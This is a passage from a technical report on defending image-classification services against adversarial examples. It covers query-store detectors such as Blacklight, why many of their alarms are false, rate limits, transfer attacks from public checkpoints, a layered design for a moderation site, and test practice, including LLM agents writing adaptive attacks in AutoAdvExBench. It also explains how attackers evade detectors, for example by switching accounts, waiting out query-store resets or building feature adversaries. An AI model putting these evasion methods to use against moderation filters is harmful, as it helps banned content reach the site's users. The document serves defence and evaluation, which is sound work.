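where $e_i$ and $e_p$ are the encodings of a picture and an altered copy of it, and $e_j$ and $e_n$ are the encodings of two different pictures. The first term pulls the copies together. The second pushes different pictures apart until the distance between them reaches $m$.

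The detector raises an alarm when a query's average distance to the 50 nearest queries from the same account falls below a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that 0.1% of CIFAR-10's training images would trigger an alarm if a user sent them all in random order.

In tests on CIFAR-10, the label-only NES attack still produced the chosen label every time, but it needed 325,200 queries on average and triggered 6,377 alarms. The Boundary Attack needed 14,720 queries and triggered 288. Both attacks triggered about one alarm for every 51 queries. This is the highest rate the design allows, because the test needs 50 earlier queries and the service deletes the account's stored queries after each alarm.

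If the attacker loses an account at every alarm, the Boundary Attack uses 288 accounts for a single image. Chen and colleagues also designed attacks that disguise their queries, and the most successful used 97. Needing that many accounts is a serious obstacle if each requires its own credit card, but a small one if an email address is enough. An attacker with a single account would have to wait for the store of past queries to empty before each alarm. If the service keeps queries for 100 hours, 97 waits take more than 13 months.

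The main weakness is that the service still answers 50 of every 51 attack queries. When Li and colleagues let attackers continue from new accounts, 78% to 100% of attacks succeeded, depending on the method.

### Rejecting queries from any account

Li and colleagues designed Blacklight to compare each query with those from all accounts, so that switching accounts doesn't help. It computes a fingerprint for each image in four steps:

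1. Shift every pixel value by a secret amount and round it to coarse levels, 50 brightness steps apart.
2. Write all the values in one long row and take every run of 50 neighbouring values. An Inception-v3 input has 268,154 such runs.
3. Turn each run into a code with a cryptographic hash, a function whose output changes completely if any part of the input changes.
4. Keep the 50 largest codes.

If more than 25 of the 50 codes match those of an earlier image, the service refuses to answer.

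Two queries from the same NES batch differ by about 0.3 of a brightness step per value, so only about 0.6% of values differ after rounding. If those values are scattered independently, about three-quarters of the 50-value runs keep the same code, so about 37 of the 50 stored codes should match. Different photographs rarely share a run, except in large plain areas such as a black background.

The table gives results for six of the eight attacks on a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet. Each attack aimed for a chosen label and could send up to 100,000 queries. The limit on each perturbation was 12.75/255. This limit applied to the largest change for NES with scores, ECO (another attack that uses scores) and label-only NES, and to the root-mean-square change for the rest.

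| Attack | Service returns | Attack queries detected | Queries before first detection | Success without Blacklight | Average queries without Blacklight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | scores | 99.4% | 2 | 99% | 11,201 |
| ECO | scores | 99.6% | 2 | 93% | 11,304 |
| NES | label only | 98.2% | 2 | 20% | 63,492 |
| Boundary | label only | 95.1% | 42 | 74% | 67,356 |
| HopSkipJump | label only | 98.7% | 7 | 99% | 12,402 |
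| SurFree | label only | 97.6% | 7 | 100% | 8,783 |

When the service rejected the queries that Blacklight detected, none of the eight attacks succeeded. Li and colleagues didn't test an Inception network. But Blacklight needs only the incoming images, so an operator can put it in front of any classifier.

Blacklight is also fast. Comparing one ImageNet picture with a million others pixel by pixel took 23 minutes, whereas Blacklight searches 100,000 fingerprints in a few milliseconds. The search time hardly grows as more fingerprints are stored, because each code leads directly to the earlier images that share it. The 2019 detector, with a million small images in a single store, added a delay about 240 times as long as the prediction.

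Each fingerprint takes 1,600 bytes, compared with 512 for the 2019 detector's encodings. A service with 10 million queries a day would still need only about 16 GB to store a day's fingerprints. Li and colleagues suggest clearing the store every day or two. They estimate that an attacker who waited for a daily reset after each rejection would need about three years to complete an attack on one CIFAR-10 image, even with the fastest attack they tested.

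Choi, Shin and Choi (2023) introduced PIHA, which uses a perceptual hash, a code designed to stay similar when a picture changes only slightly. As Hooda and colleagues describe it, PIHA blurs the image, keeps only the hue, adds up the values in blocks of 7×7 and records how each block compares with its neighbours. This should tolerate more alteration than Blacklight's exact matching of runs, but it may also match more unrelated pictures from honest users. When Li and colleagues tried a different perceptual hash, dhash, it wrongly flagged over 10% of a set of Flickr photographs and 67% of a set of video frames.

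### How many alarms are real?

Blacklight's false positive rate was below 0.1% on the standard test sets. For a more realistic test, Li and colleagues searched Flickr for 20 ImageNet labels and ran the detector on 80,000 photographs for each. The rate ranged from 0.03% for "fly" to 1.01% for "snail" and averaged about 0.37%. These figures exclude duplicates, which made up about 1.3% of the photographs. A service can repeat its earlier answer to an exact duplicate, which gives an attacker no new information.

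Even 0.1% is a lot for a large service. Suppose 10 million honest queries arrive in a day and the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of them, which means 10,000 wrong rejections. If 5,000 attack queries arrive on the same day and the detector catches 90%, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{5{,}000\times0.9}{5{,}000\times0.9+10{,}000{,}000\times0.001}=\frac{4{,}500}{14{,}500}\approx31\%$$

At the average false positive rate from the Flickr test, the service would wrongly reject about 37,000 honest queries, and only 11% of alarms would be real. For 90% of alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.005%, or one honest query in 20,000.

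How the service responds to an alarm matters as much as its detection rate. Wrongly rejecting a photograph inconveniences one user, although a slightly cropped copy may also be rejected because it resembles the first. Banning an account after every alarm would lock out thousands of honest customers a day.

### What limits a detector

A stricter similarity threshold catches fewer attacks, and a looser one flags more honest users. Hooda and colleagues tried to work out how far any detector can escape this trade-off. Their simplest model rounds each of an image's $d$ values to the nearest level and raises an alarm only if every rounded value matches an earlier query. The attacker adds Gaussian noise of strength $\beta$, measured in level widths. A value in the middle of its level stays there with probability $2\Phi(0.5/\beta)-1$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The detector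 misses the query if even one value moves to another level, so

$$\alpha^{det}\le 1-\Big(1-\big(2\Phi(0.5/\beta)-1\big)^d\Big)\big(1-\alpha^{fp}\big)$$

where $\alpha^{det}$ is the detection rate and $\alpha^{fp}$ the false positive rate. For Inception-v3's 268,203 values and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the limit is 86% when the noise is 10% of a level's width, but only 0.1% when it is 12%. A practical detector therefore has to accept partial matches, as Blacklight does.

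Hooda and colleagues print $(2-2\Phi(0.5/\beta))^d$ in place of the large bracket. This is the probability that every value changes level, although the detector misses the query if even one value does. Their inequality is still true, but for a photograph it allows a detection rate of almost 100%.

They also derive a limit for more general feature extractors:

$$\alpha^{det}\le\Pr\Big(\|\delta\|_2\le\frac{K_U}{K_L}\cdot\frac{M}{1-\alpha^{fp}}\Big)$$

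Here $\delta$ is the attacker's noise and $M$ is the average distance between honest users' images. $K_U$ and $K_L$ are the largest and smallest factors by which the extractor can multiply a distance. This limit is also close to 100% in practice, because honest users' photographs are much farther apart than attack queries. Lowering the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% barely changes the limit.

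Their measurements are better evidence for the trade-off. They ran Blacklight and PIHA on up to a million images, and catching more attack queries always meant flagging more legitimate ones. Stronger noise worsened the trade-off, and on ImageNet both detectors did poorly once the noise's standard deviation exceeded about 2.6/255. Stronger noise also hinders the attacker, because it makes the estimated gradient less useful.

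In Li and colleagues' own tests on CIFAR-10, Blacklight detected only 40% of Boundary Attacks when they allowed changes of up to 51/255. Lowering the threshold from 25 shared codes to 15 raised detection to 95%, but also raised the false positive rate from about zero to 0.74%. In the example above, that would mean 74,000 wrong rejections a day.

Feng, Hooda and colleagues (*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, 2023) raised the success rate of query attacks against four stateful detectors, including these three, from nearly 0% to nearly 100%.

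### Looking at more than one pair of queries

Several newer detectors are designed to get more evidence from the same traffic. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) argues that comparing a new query with one earlier query at a time is unreliable, because two harmless pictures can look alike by chance. In the base-rate example, many of the 4,500 real alarms might come from one long series of matching images, while most of the false alarms would come from unrelated pairs. *Mind the Gap* (2025) analyses how an attack updates its queries. *AdvQDet* (2024) still looks for the most similar earlier query, but uses adversarial contrastive prompt tuning to recognise it.

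Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, use the classifier's scores as a second test. Their detector first collects groups of similar queries, with a threshold loose enough to catch disguised attacks. Once a group has at least 15 queries, the detector examines the score of the label that the first query received. An attack chooses each query on the basis of earlier answers, so its scores tend to follow a trend. The Ljung–Box test measures this:

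$$Q=n(n+2)\sum_{k=1}^{h}\frac{\hat\rho_k^2}{n-k}$$

Here $n$ is the number of queries in the group, $\hat\rho_k$ is the correlation between scores that are $k$ queries apart, and $h$ is the largest gap considered. The detector flags the group if a $Q$ this large would occur less than 2.5% of the time in scores with no such correlation.

Lee and colleagues mixed attack queries with 5,000 ordinary images and 2,000 camera stills with nearly identical backgrounds. The table shows their results, averaged over five attacks on an ImageNet classifier.

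| Detector | "True positive rate" | "False positive rate" |
|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, default settings | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned | 54% | 0% |
| Two-phase detector | 100% | 6% |

The last column probably gives the share of flagged queries that were honest, not the share of honest queries that were flagged. The paper defines the false positive rate this way for this test, and the definition fits the numbers better, since most of Blacklight's errors came from the stills, which made up only 29% of the honest images. If so, the 6% depends on how common attacks were in the test and would be much higher in normal traffic.

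A second test avoids this problem. It used 300 honest sequences of 50 images each. Each sequence contained unrelated pictures, noisy copies of one picture, or successive camera stills. The two-phase detector flagged none, so its false positive rate on such sequences is probably below about 1%. Blacklight flagged all the sequences of very similar images. Continuous video could still be a problem for the two-phase detector, because scores may drift as someone walks through the scene. The five attacks also didn't include NES, which sends batches of noisy copies much like one type of honest sequence.

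Lee and colleagues report that their detector also withstood the attack from the 2023 study, though they were testing their own design. Collecting more evidence also takes time, and on ImageNet the detector identified attacks within 45 queries on average. The Square attack at 12.75/255 needed a median of 24 queries to make Inception-v3 mislabel an image, so it would often succeed before being detected. At 4/255, the median was 391 queries, so the detector would usually have enough time to identify the attack.

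### Giving less away in each answer

An operator can hide the scores and return only the top label, but honest users then can't tell a confident answer from a guess, see the second-best label or set their own threshold for human review. Hiding the scores made the targeted NES attack on Inception-v3 need far more queries, but newer attacks have nearly closed that gap. In Li and colleagues' tests, HopSkipJump and SurFree used only labels and needed about as many queries as NES needed with scores. They were allowed a somewhat larger root-mean-square perturbation, but hiding the scores no longer looks like much of an obstacle.

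Rounding the scores is a milder measure, and few honest users need the third decimal place. Its effect depends on how confident the classifier is. If the service rounds probabilities to whole percentages, the logit of the top label has to fall by about 0.04 relative to the others to lower the displayed figure by one point near 50%, but by about 0.4 near 98%. With the linear score used earlier, the noise in a single NES query typically shifts the score by 0.0005, so most of the attack's measurements would show no change. Attacks that make larger changes would be less affected. Rounding also can't protect better than hiding the scores, since an attacker can ignore them.

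The operator can also add randomness. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* points out that query attacks rely on each answer being for the exact image sent. Adding a little noise to the image before classification means this is no longer true. In the PuriDefense tests, noise strong enough to stop most Square attacks also made the classifier less accurate on ordinary images. Noise added only to the returned scores leaves the label unchanged, so honest users just get less precise scores. An attacker can average out either kind of noise by repeating queries, but a service with a query store can prevent this by returning the same answer to every exact repeat.

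Li and colleagues considered sending false scores to detected attackers, but chose to reject their queries instead. False scores take more computation and record-keeping, and the service has to avoid giving the attacker a useful one. False alarms would also do more harm. In the base-rate example, 10,000 queries a day from honest users would get wrong answers without warning, whereas a rejected user at least knows that something went wrong.

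### Rate limits

A rate limit caps the number of queries an account can make in a given time. According to Chen and colleagues, Google Cloud Vision allowed 1,800 queries a minute in 2019. At that rate, the typical targeted NES attack on Inception-v3 takes less than seven minutes if the service returns scores and 25 hours if it doesn't, so the limit was no real defence against query attacks.

Much lower limits can work against long attacks. With 100 queries a day, HopSkipJump's 12,402 queries would take a single account about four months. A typical Square attack on Inception-v3 would take four days at 4/255, and one at 12.75/255 would usually finish on the first day. An attacker with many accounts can divide the queries among them, so the protection from a rate limit or a ban depends on how hard it is to open new accounts.

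Query limits mainly burden honest customers with large image collections, such as a shop that wants to label its whole catalogue. An operator could give higher limits to customers whose identity it has checked, but an attacker who gained access to one of their accounts would get the higher limit too.

### One upload is enough

None of these measures stops a transfer attack, because the attacker uploads only the finished image. The query store contains no earlier versions to compare it with. Hiding the scores, rounding them or adding noise makes no difference, because the attacker doesn't need scores from the service. A single query is also within any rate limit.

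There are two partial exceptions. First, if the operator already has the original picture, for instance on a list of banned images, a perceptual hash could recognise the altered copy. PhotoDNA, which finds known images of child abuse, is built to do this. The second exception is when an attacker needs to train a private surrogate model on the service's answers, which takes many queries. Hooda and colleagues report that SEAT, which detects attempts to copy a model, can force an attacker to create as many as 65 accounts to copy one.

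The classifier itself has to resist the perturbations from other transfer attacks. Chen et al. and Li et al. therefore both tested their detectors together with ensemble adversarial training. In Chen et al.'s tests on CIFAR-10, this training reduced the success rate of a one-step transfer attack from 73.8% to 14.4%, but raised the error rate on unaltered images from 7.8% to 14.6%.

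## Which defences should an operator combine, and how should it test them?

None of the defences described so far works against every kind of attacker. A query store can't detect an adversarial image that someone finished on another network, and training against public networks stops helping once the service's own weights leak. An operator therefore needs several defences, and the right combination depends on how much harm a wrong label could do, where the network's weights came from and what the service returns to its users.

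### What does a wrong label cost?

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) notes that the harm from an attack, and the way an attacker would cause it, depend on the domain. An app that sorts holiday photographs is at little risk, because hardly anyone gains from making it label a dog as a cat. A filter that keeps banned pictures off a website is at greater risk, because people try to get past it and one picture that gets through may do lasting damage.

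Most defences also cause extra mistakes on ordinary uploads. Suppose that a share $q$ of uploads are attacks. A defence lowers the error rate on those by $\Delta_a$ and raises the error rate on ordinary uploads by $\Delta_c$. If a successful attack costs $C_a$ and an ordinary mistake costs $C_c$, the defence is worth having when

$$q\,\Delta_a\,C_a>(1-q)\,\Delta_c\,C_c$$

PubDef, which trains on perturbations from public networks, lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet by 1.8 points and raised accuracy under the worst transfer attack from zero to 63%. If all mistakes are equally harmful, it reduces total harm once attacks make up more than 2.8% of uploads, which is a lot for most services. If a successful attack is 100 times as harmful as an ordinary mistake, the threshold falls to about one attack in 3,500 uploads. These estimates leave out computing costs, and the operator can only guess at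 $q$, the share of uploads that are attacks, but it can use even a rough guess to rule out some defences.

### A public checkpoint is close to a copy of the model

An operator who wants an Inception-v3 for its own labels will usually download a public checkpoint, which is a file of trained weights, and fine-tune it by replacing the last layer and training the result on its own pictures. Fine-tuning often leaves the earlier layers unchanged or nearly so, and an attacker can download the same checkpoint.

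Keeping the new last layer secret helps much less than one might expect. Write $h(x)$ for the 2,048 averages that Inception-v3 computes just before its last layer. The attacker takes a picture $x^*$ that the service would label differently from $x$, and looks for

$$\min_{x'}\ \|h(x')-h(x^*)\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

The last layer computes the logits as $Wh(x)+b$, so the logits for $x'$ and $x^*$ differ by $W(h(x')-h(x^*))$. If $h(x')$ and $h(x^*)$ match closely enough, the service gives both pictures the same label, whatever $W$ and $b$ are. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) calls such images feature adversaries and reports that they also get past many defences that try to detect adversarial examples.

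Fine-tuning every layer makes the operator's network differ more from the public checkpoint, but perhaps not by much. In the earlier linear example, if fine-tuning leaves the signs of 99% of the weights unchanged, a perturbation computed on the checkpoint keeps 98% of its effect. The momentum attack in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues fooled its own surrogate on 99.9% of images but Inception-v3 on only 37.4%. That gap is roughly how much private weights protect against this attack, and an operator who fine-tunes a public checkpoint probably loses most of that protection. The 2017 contest offers some indirect support, because the winning targeted attack probably got much of its score from defences built on public networks.

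It is sensible to keep secret which checkpoint the service started from, but only a few are popular, and an attacker can compute a perturbation on all of them together. (Disclosing only that a defence exists does far less harm, as the game-theoretic study described earlier found.) Training from scratch helps more, as Kurakin and colleagues' two separately trained copies of Inception-v3 showed. An operator without a million labelled photographs could instead start from an adversarially trained checkpoint, which keeps some of its resistance even if the attacker has the same file.

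### The defences side by side

The table compares the main defences against an attacker who has the weights, one who can send many queries, and one who sends a single finished image. The percentages are accuracies under attack on ImageNet at 4/255, from the tests in earlier sections. Those tests used different networks and attacks, so gaps of a few points between rows don't show which defence is better.

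| Defence | Has the weights | Sends queries | Sends one finished image | Extra computing and delay per upload | Clean accuracy lost | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step adversarial training | up to about 60% | 47% (Square) | good | none | about 4 points on average, 19 in one older test | yes |
| Training on public networks' perturbations | none | little | 63% | none | 2 points | yes |
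| Random noise on the image | little | 60% (Square), less if the attacker repeats queries | probably little | almost none | 12 points | no |
| Random resizing, 30 versions | little | not measured | weak against strong attacks | about 37 times the computing | hardly any | no |
| Diffusion purification | less than first reported | not measured | weak against the strongest attack | about 50 runs of a large network | depends on the noise | no |
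| Randomised smoothing, 100 copies | proved, but only for tiny changes | the same | the same | 100 times the computing, 0.15 seconds in one test | about 11 points | yes, or a denoiser |
| Query store | none | stops standard attacks, not all adapted ones | none | a few milliseconds | none, but flags about 0.4% of honest uploads | no |
| Returning only a label | none | little against recent attacks | none | none | none | no |
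| Matching known pictures | listed pictures only | listed pictures only | listed pictures only | small | none | no |

Adversarial training is the only defence here that gives substantial protection in all three situations without slowing the service down. A query store combines well with it because it uses few resources and covers the attacks that adversarial training doesn't stop. Diffusion purification seems hard to justify for a large service, since it uses the most resources and still doesn't stop the strongest transfer attack.

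### A moderation service, layer by layer

Take a website that receives a million photographs a day and runs a fine-tuned Inception-v3 to keep out several kinds of banned picture.

The operator should start with the code that decodes and resizes uploads. This code can flatten transparent images onto the site's background and shrink pictures by averaging over all the original pixels. This stops an attacker from hiding a second picture in a large file and requires almost no extra resources. Every later defence depends on this step, because even a perfectly robust classifier is useless if it receives a different picture from the one visitors see.

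The next layer compares each image with known banned pictures, using a perceptual hash. A change of a few brightness steps may fool the classifier but should rarely defeat a hash designed to survive recompression. So this layer stops most people who perturb a picture that moderators have already removed. An attacker can try to evade the hash too, but the same image must then pass two quite different tests.

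If the banned picture is new, the classifier has to resist the perturbation. The operator could fine-tune all of Inception-v3's layers on its own photographs and on perturbed copies of them. PubDef's results suggest computing the perturbations on an ordinary network, an adversarially trained one and one trained to withstand noise and blur. I would also compute them on the original checkpoint, which I expect to matter most because an attacker would try it first. The operator would have to measure how well this works on Inception-v3. If it works badly, the adversarially trained ConvNeXt-L described earlier is a safer, though probably slower, base.

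The website can withhold scores but not its decision, because the uploader sees whether the picture appears. Label-only attacks therefore remain possible, and the defence against them is a query store that covers all accounts. When the store raises an alarm, the service can hold the picture for human review. At the average false positive rate in Blacklight's Flickr test, about 0.37%, the store would hold 3,700 honest uploads a day. At ten seconds each, reviewing them would take a little over ten hours. The software should group near-identical pictures, because a single query attack could otherwise send reviewers thousands of variants to check separately.

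Sending pictures to human reviewers when the classifier is unsure catches fewer attacks than it seems to, because an attacker who aims for a margin can make the classifier confident in the wrong answer. Reviewers therefore also need to see some pictures selected for reasons unrelated to the classifier's score, such as a user report or passing 10,000 views. A random sample helps the operator estimate how many banned pictures are getting through, although it has almost no chance of stopping any particular one. If one published picture in 1,000 is a missed banned one, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 63% chance of including at least one.

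User reports are a good second signal because they don't depend on the network. Suppose 37% of perturbed new pictures get past the classifier, as in PubDef's worst case, and users fail to report half of all banned pictures in time. If the two failures are independent, 0.37 × 0.5, or 18.5%, get past both. But if the attacker posts mainly in closed groups where nobody complains, the figure can be as high as 37%. A second ImageNet classifier would be a worse choice than user reports because a perturbation made on several networks together may well fool both classifiers. It also costs as much to run as the original.

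None of these layers reliably stops an attacker who perturbs a new banned picture using public networks and uploads it once to a small audience. Larger perturbations and patches make this attack easier, and the 37% figure applies only to changes of up to 4/255. The operator can limit how far such a picture spreads, but it can't promise to keep every one out.

### Why many tests are too easy

An operator who combines these layers still has to test whether they work, and researchers have a poor record of judging their own defences. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences published at three leading machine-learning conferences. Almost all the designers had tested their defences with adaptive attacks, which hardly anyone did in 2017. The team still got past all thirteen, and reduced the accuracy of most to about that of an undefended or otherwise ordinary baseline.

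Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break these defences. The designers had often tested a new defence with an attack that broke an earlier one, without adapting it. For example, k-winners-take-all keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the others to zero. A tiny change to the image changes which values survive, so the output changes abruptly and the gradient is useless, which is another case of obfuscated gradients. Tramèr and colleagues recommend trying other ways of optimising the same loss, including query attacks, which sometimes work where the gradient doesn't.

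Their other advice is mostly about keeping the attack simple. The tester should attack the whole defence if possible, and otherwise find the one or two parts that really matter and aim at those. The loss should also be consistent, meaning that a better value always corresponds to a stronger attack. This is easy to get wrong with several layers. An attack that only maximises the classifier's error may settle on images that the hash or another check rejects. One consistent choice is

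$$L(x')=\max_j\, m_j(x')$$

where $m_j(x')$ measures how far layer $j$ is from accepting the image and is negative once it accepts. The tester minimises $L$, which is negative exactly when every layer lets the image through. (It may still be hard to optimise, which is a separate problem.)

Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone, because the attack used during training was too weak. Since adding a layer can reduce protection, the operator should test the service with and without each one and remove any that don't help.

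### What a sound test includes

The operator should write down the perturbation budgets, the test images and the pass mark before running anything, so that it isn't tempted to report the budget at which the defence looks best. The moderation service might test budgets of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255, plus a patch and ordinary edits such as cropping. Ordinary edits matter because an attacker only needs the picture to remain recognisable. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Position* that resistance to small changes is necessary but not sufficient.

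Plotting accuracy against the budget is a useful check on the attack. With a large enough budget, an attacker can replace the whole picture, so a curve that levels off well above zero usually means that the attack isn't working. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) proposes evaluating robustness with ensembles of attacks that each look for the smallest successful change, which gives information about all budgets at once. Measured accuracy also depends on the number of attack steps. *Critical Checkpoints for Evaluating Defence Models Against Adversarial Attack and Robustness* (Tekwani and Parmar, 2022) reproduces results for a model that was 51.5% accurate after 1,000 steps and 7.6% after a million.

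AutoAttack is a sensible first test for the classifier. It combines two versions of projected gradient descent that choose their own step sizes, a search for the smallest successful change, and the Square attack. An image counts as robust only if all four fail:

$$\text{robust accuracy}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_j\ \mathbf 1\big[f(A_j(x_i))=y_i\big]$$

Here $A_j(x_i)$ is the image that attack $j$ produces, and the bracket is 1 when the label is correct. Taking the minimum for each image is stricter than taking the best single attack overall. If three attacks each leave 70% accuracy but fool entirely different images, only 10% of the images withstand all three. The operator can add adaptive and transfer attacks to the same formula, and each addition can lower the result but never raise it. AutoAttack alone isn't enough, because it wasn't designed for this combination of hash, query store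 and reviewers.

The transfer attacks should use several surrogates, including the original checkpoint and at least one defended network. In the study by Fenaux and colleagues, an attacker limited to undefended surrogates could lower the accuracy of defended ImageNet networks by about 3.7 points. Allowing defended surrogates as well raised this to about 7.9 points. The defended surrogate doesn't seem to need to be especially robust. Fenaux and colleagues compared ten defended surrogates on CIFAR-10 and found no clear relation between a surrogate's own robustness and how well its perturbations transferred, though ten is a small number for ruling one out.

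Finally, the test has to cover the whole pipeline. The operator can run a private copy of the service, submit finished PNG and JPEG files through the normal upload page, and count how many banned pictures are published. Such a test includes the effects of rounding, resizing, alarms and reviewers' decisions, which a test of the network alone misses. If no attack succeeds in 50 tries, the true success rate could still be as high as 6% (at 95% confidence). With 1,000 tries, the limit falls to 0.3%. These limits apply only to the attacks tested, and a new attack may succeed more often.

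Rando and colleagues argue that this kind of evaluation is becoming harder, mainly because the field has moved to language models. An image classifier has a fixed list of labels, so its mistakes are easy to count, and gradient attacks are better than people at finding inputs that fool it. Because language models give open-ended answers, researchers often use a second model to judge whether the answers are harmful, and that model can also be wrong or open to attack. The best attacks on language models still tend to come from people. Companies also update hosted models without saying so, which makes results hard to repeat.

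This matters to our moderation service if it uses a vision-language model as its second signal. The operator should restrict the model to a few fixed answers, so that errors can be counted as they are for Inception-v3, and repeat the tests regularly in case the supplier has changed something. Still, Rando and colleagues call small image perturbations a "toy" problem and consider even that largely unsolved after a decade.

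### Can AI agents do the testing?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own. Some of the same researchers later tested how well AI agents could write these attacks. In *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), agents built on large language models received the code of a defence, 1,000 images and a perturbation budget (8/255 for ImageNet). Each agent had to write an attack and return the perturbed images. It succeeded if the defended model's accuracy fell below half of its clean accuracy.

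The benchmark has 51 implementations of defences from published research and 24 tidier ones from a self-study course. The researchers found the 51 by searching over 600,000 papers and keeping 211 defences with public code. They couldn't get most of the 211 to run within a few hours.

In the first results, from March 2025, the best agent on the research code, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke only 11 of the 51 defences. It got 31 of the 51 to run in the required form, obtained usable gradients for 22, and made a one-step attack work on 13 and an iterative attack on 11. So 29 of its 40 failures came before it had attacked anything. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that don't exist in that version.

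By the conference version that July, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported much higher scores.

| Agent | Course exercises broken | Research defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Several agents combined | 87% | 37% |

These are the latest scores I know of for this benchmark, but the models in the table are more than a year old, so current agents would probably break more defences. The criterion also excludes partial successes. If an attack reduces accuracy from 80% to 45%, the defence still counts as unbroken.

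This is mostly good news for an operator. The agents in the March tests cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, so an operator can afford to run one on every new version of its service. The operator's own code already runs, which removes the step where agents failed most often. But an agent failing to break a defence is weak evidence that the defence is robust, and I wouldn't let an agent replace a skilled person. Attackers can use the same agents, but they need the defence's code for this kind of attack, which is another reason to be careful about building on public checkpoints and published defences without changing them.

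### What official guidance and the law ask

The main official document in the United States is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that classifies attacks and mitigations and defines the field's terms. NIST published it on 24 March 2025 for people who design, develop, deploy, evaluate or govern AI systems, according to National Law Review's *NIST Finalizes Cyber Attack Guidance for Adversarial Machine Learning*. NIST describes it as voluntary guidance. Operators can use it as a shared vocabulary for stating in a contract or test plan which attacks a supplier has to consider. The report classes adversarial examples as "evasion", which it treats separately from poisoning (tampering with training data) and attacks on privacy.

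The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems, which must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. The article explicitly mentions adversarial examples and requires, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that use them. It sets no perturbation budget, required accuracy or test method, so a provider has to justify its own choices. A written test plan with budgets fixed in advance would be a good start.

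The EU has postponed these duties through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The high-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as selecting job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Ordinary photograph moderation doesn't appear to be on the list, so Article 15 probably wouldn't apply to the website in the example. It could apply if someone used the same Inception-v3 to help screen job applicants.
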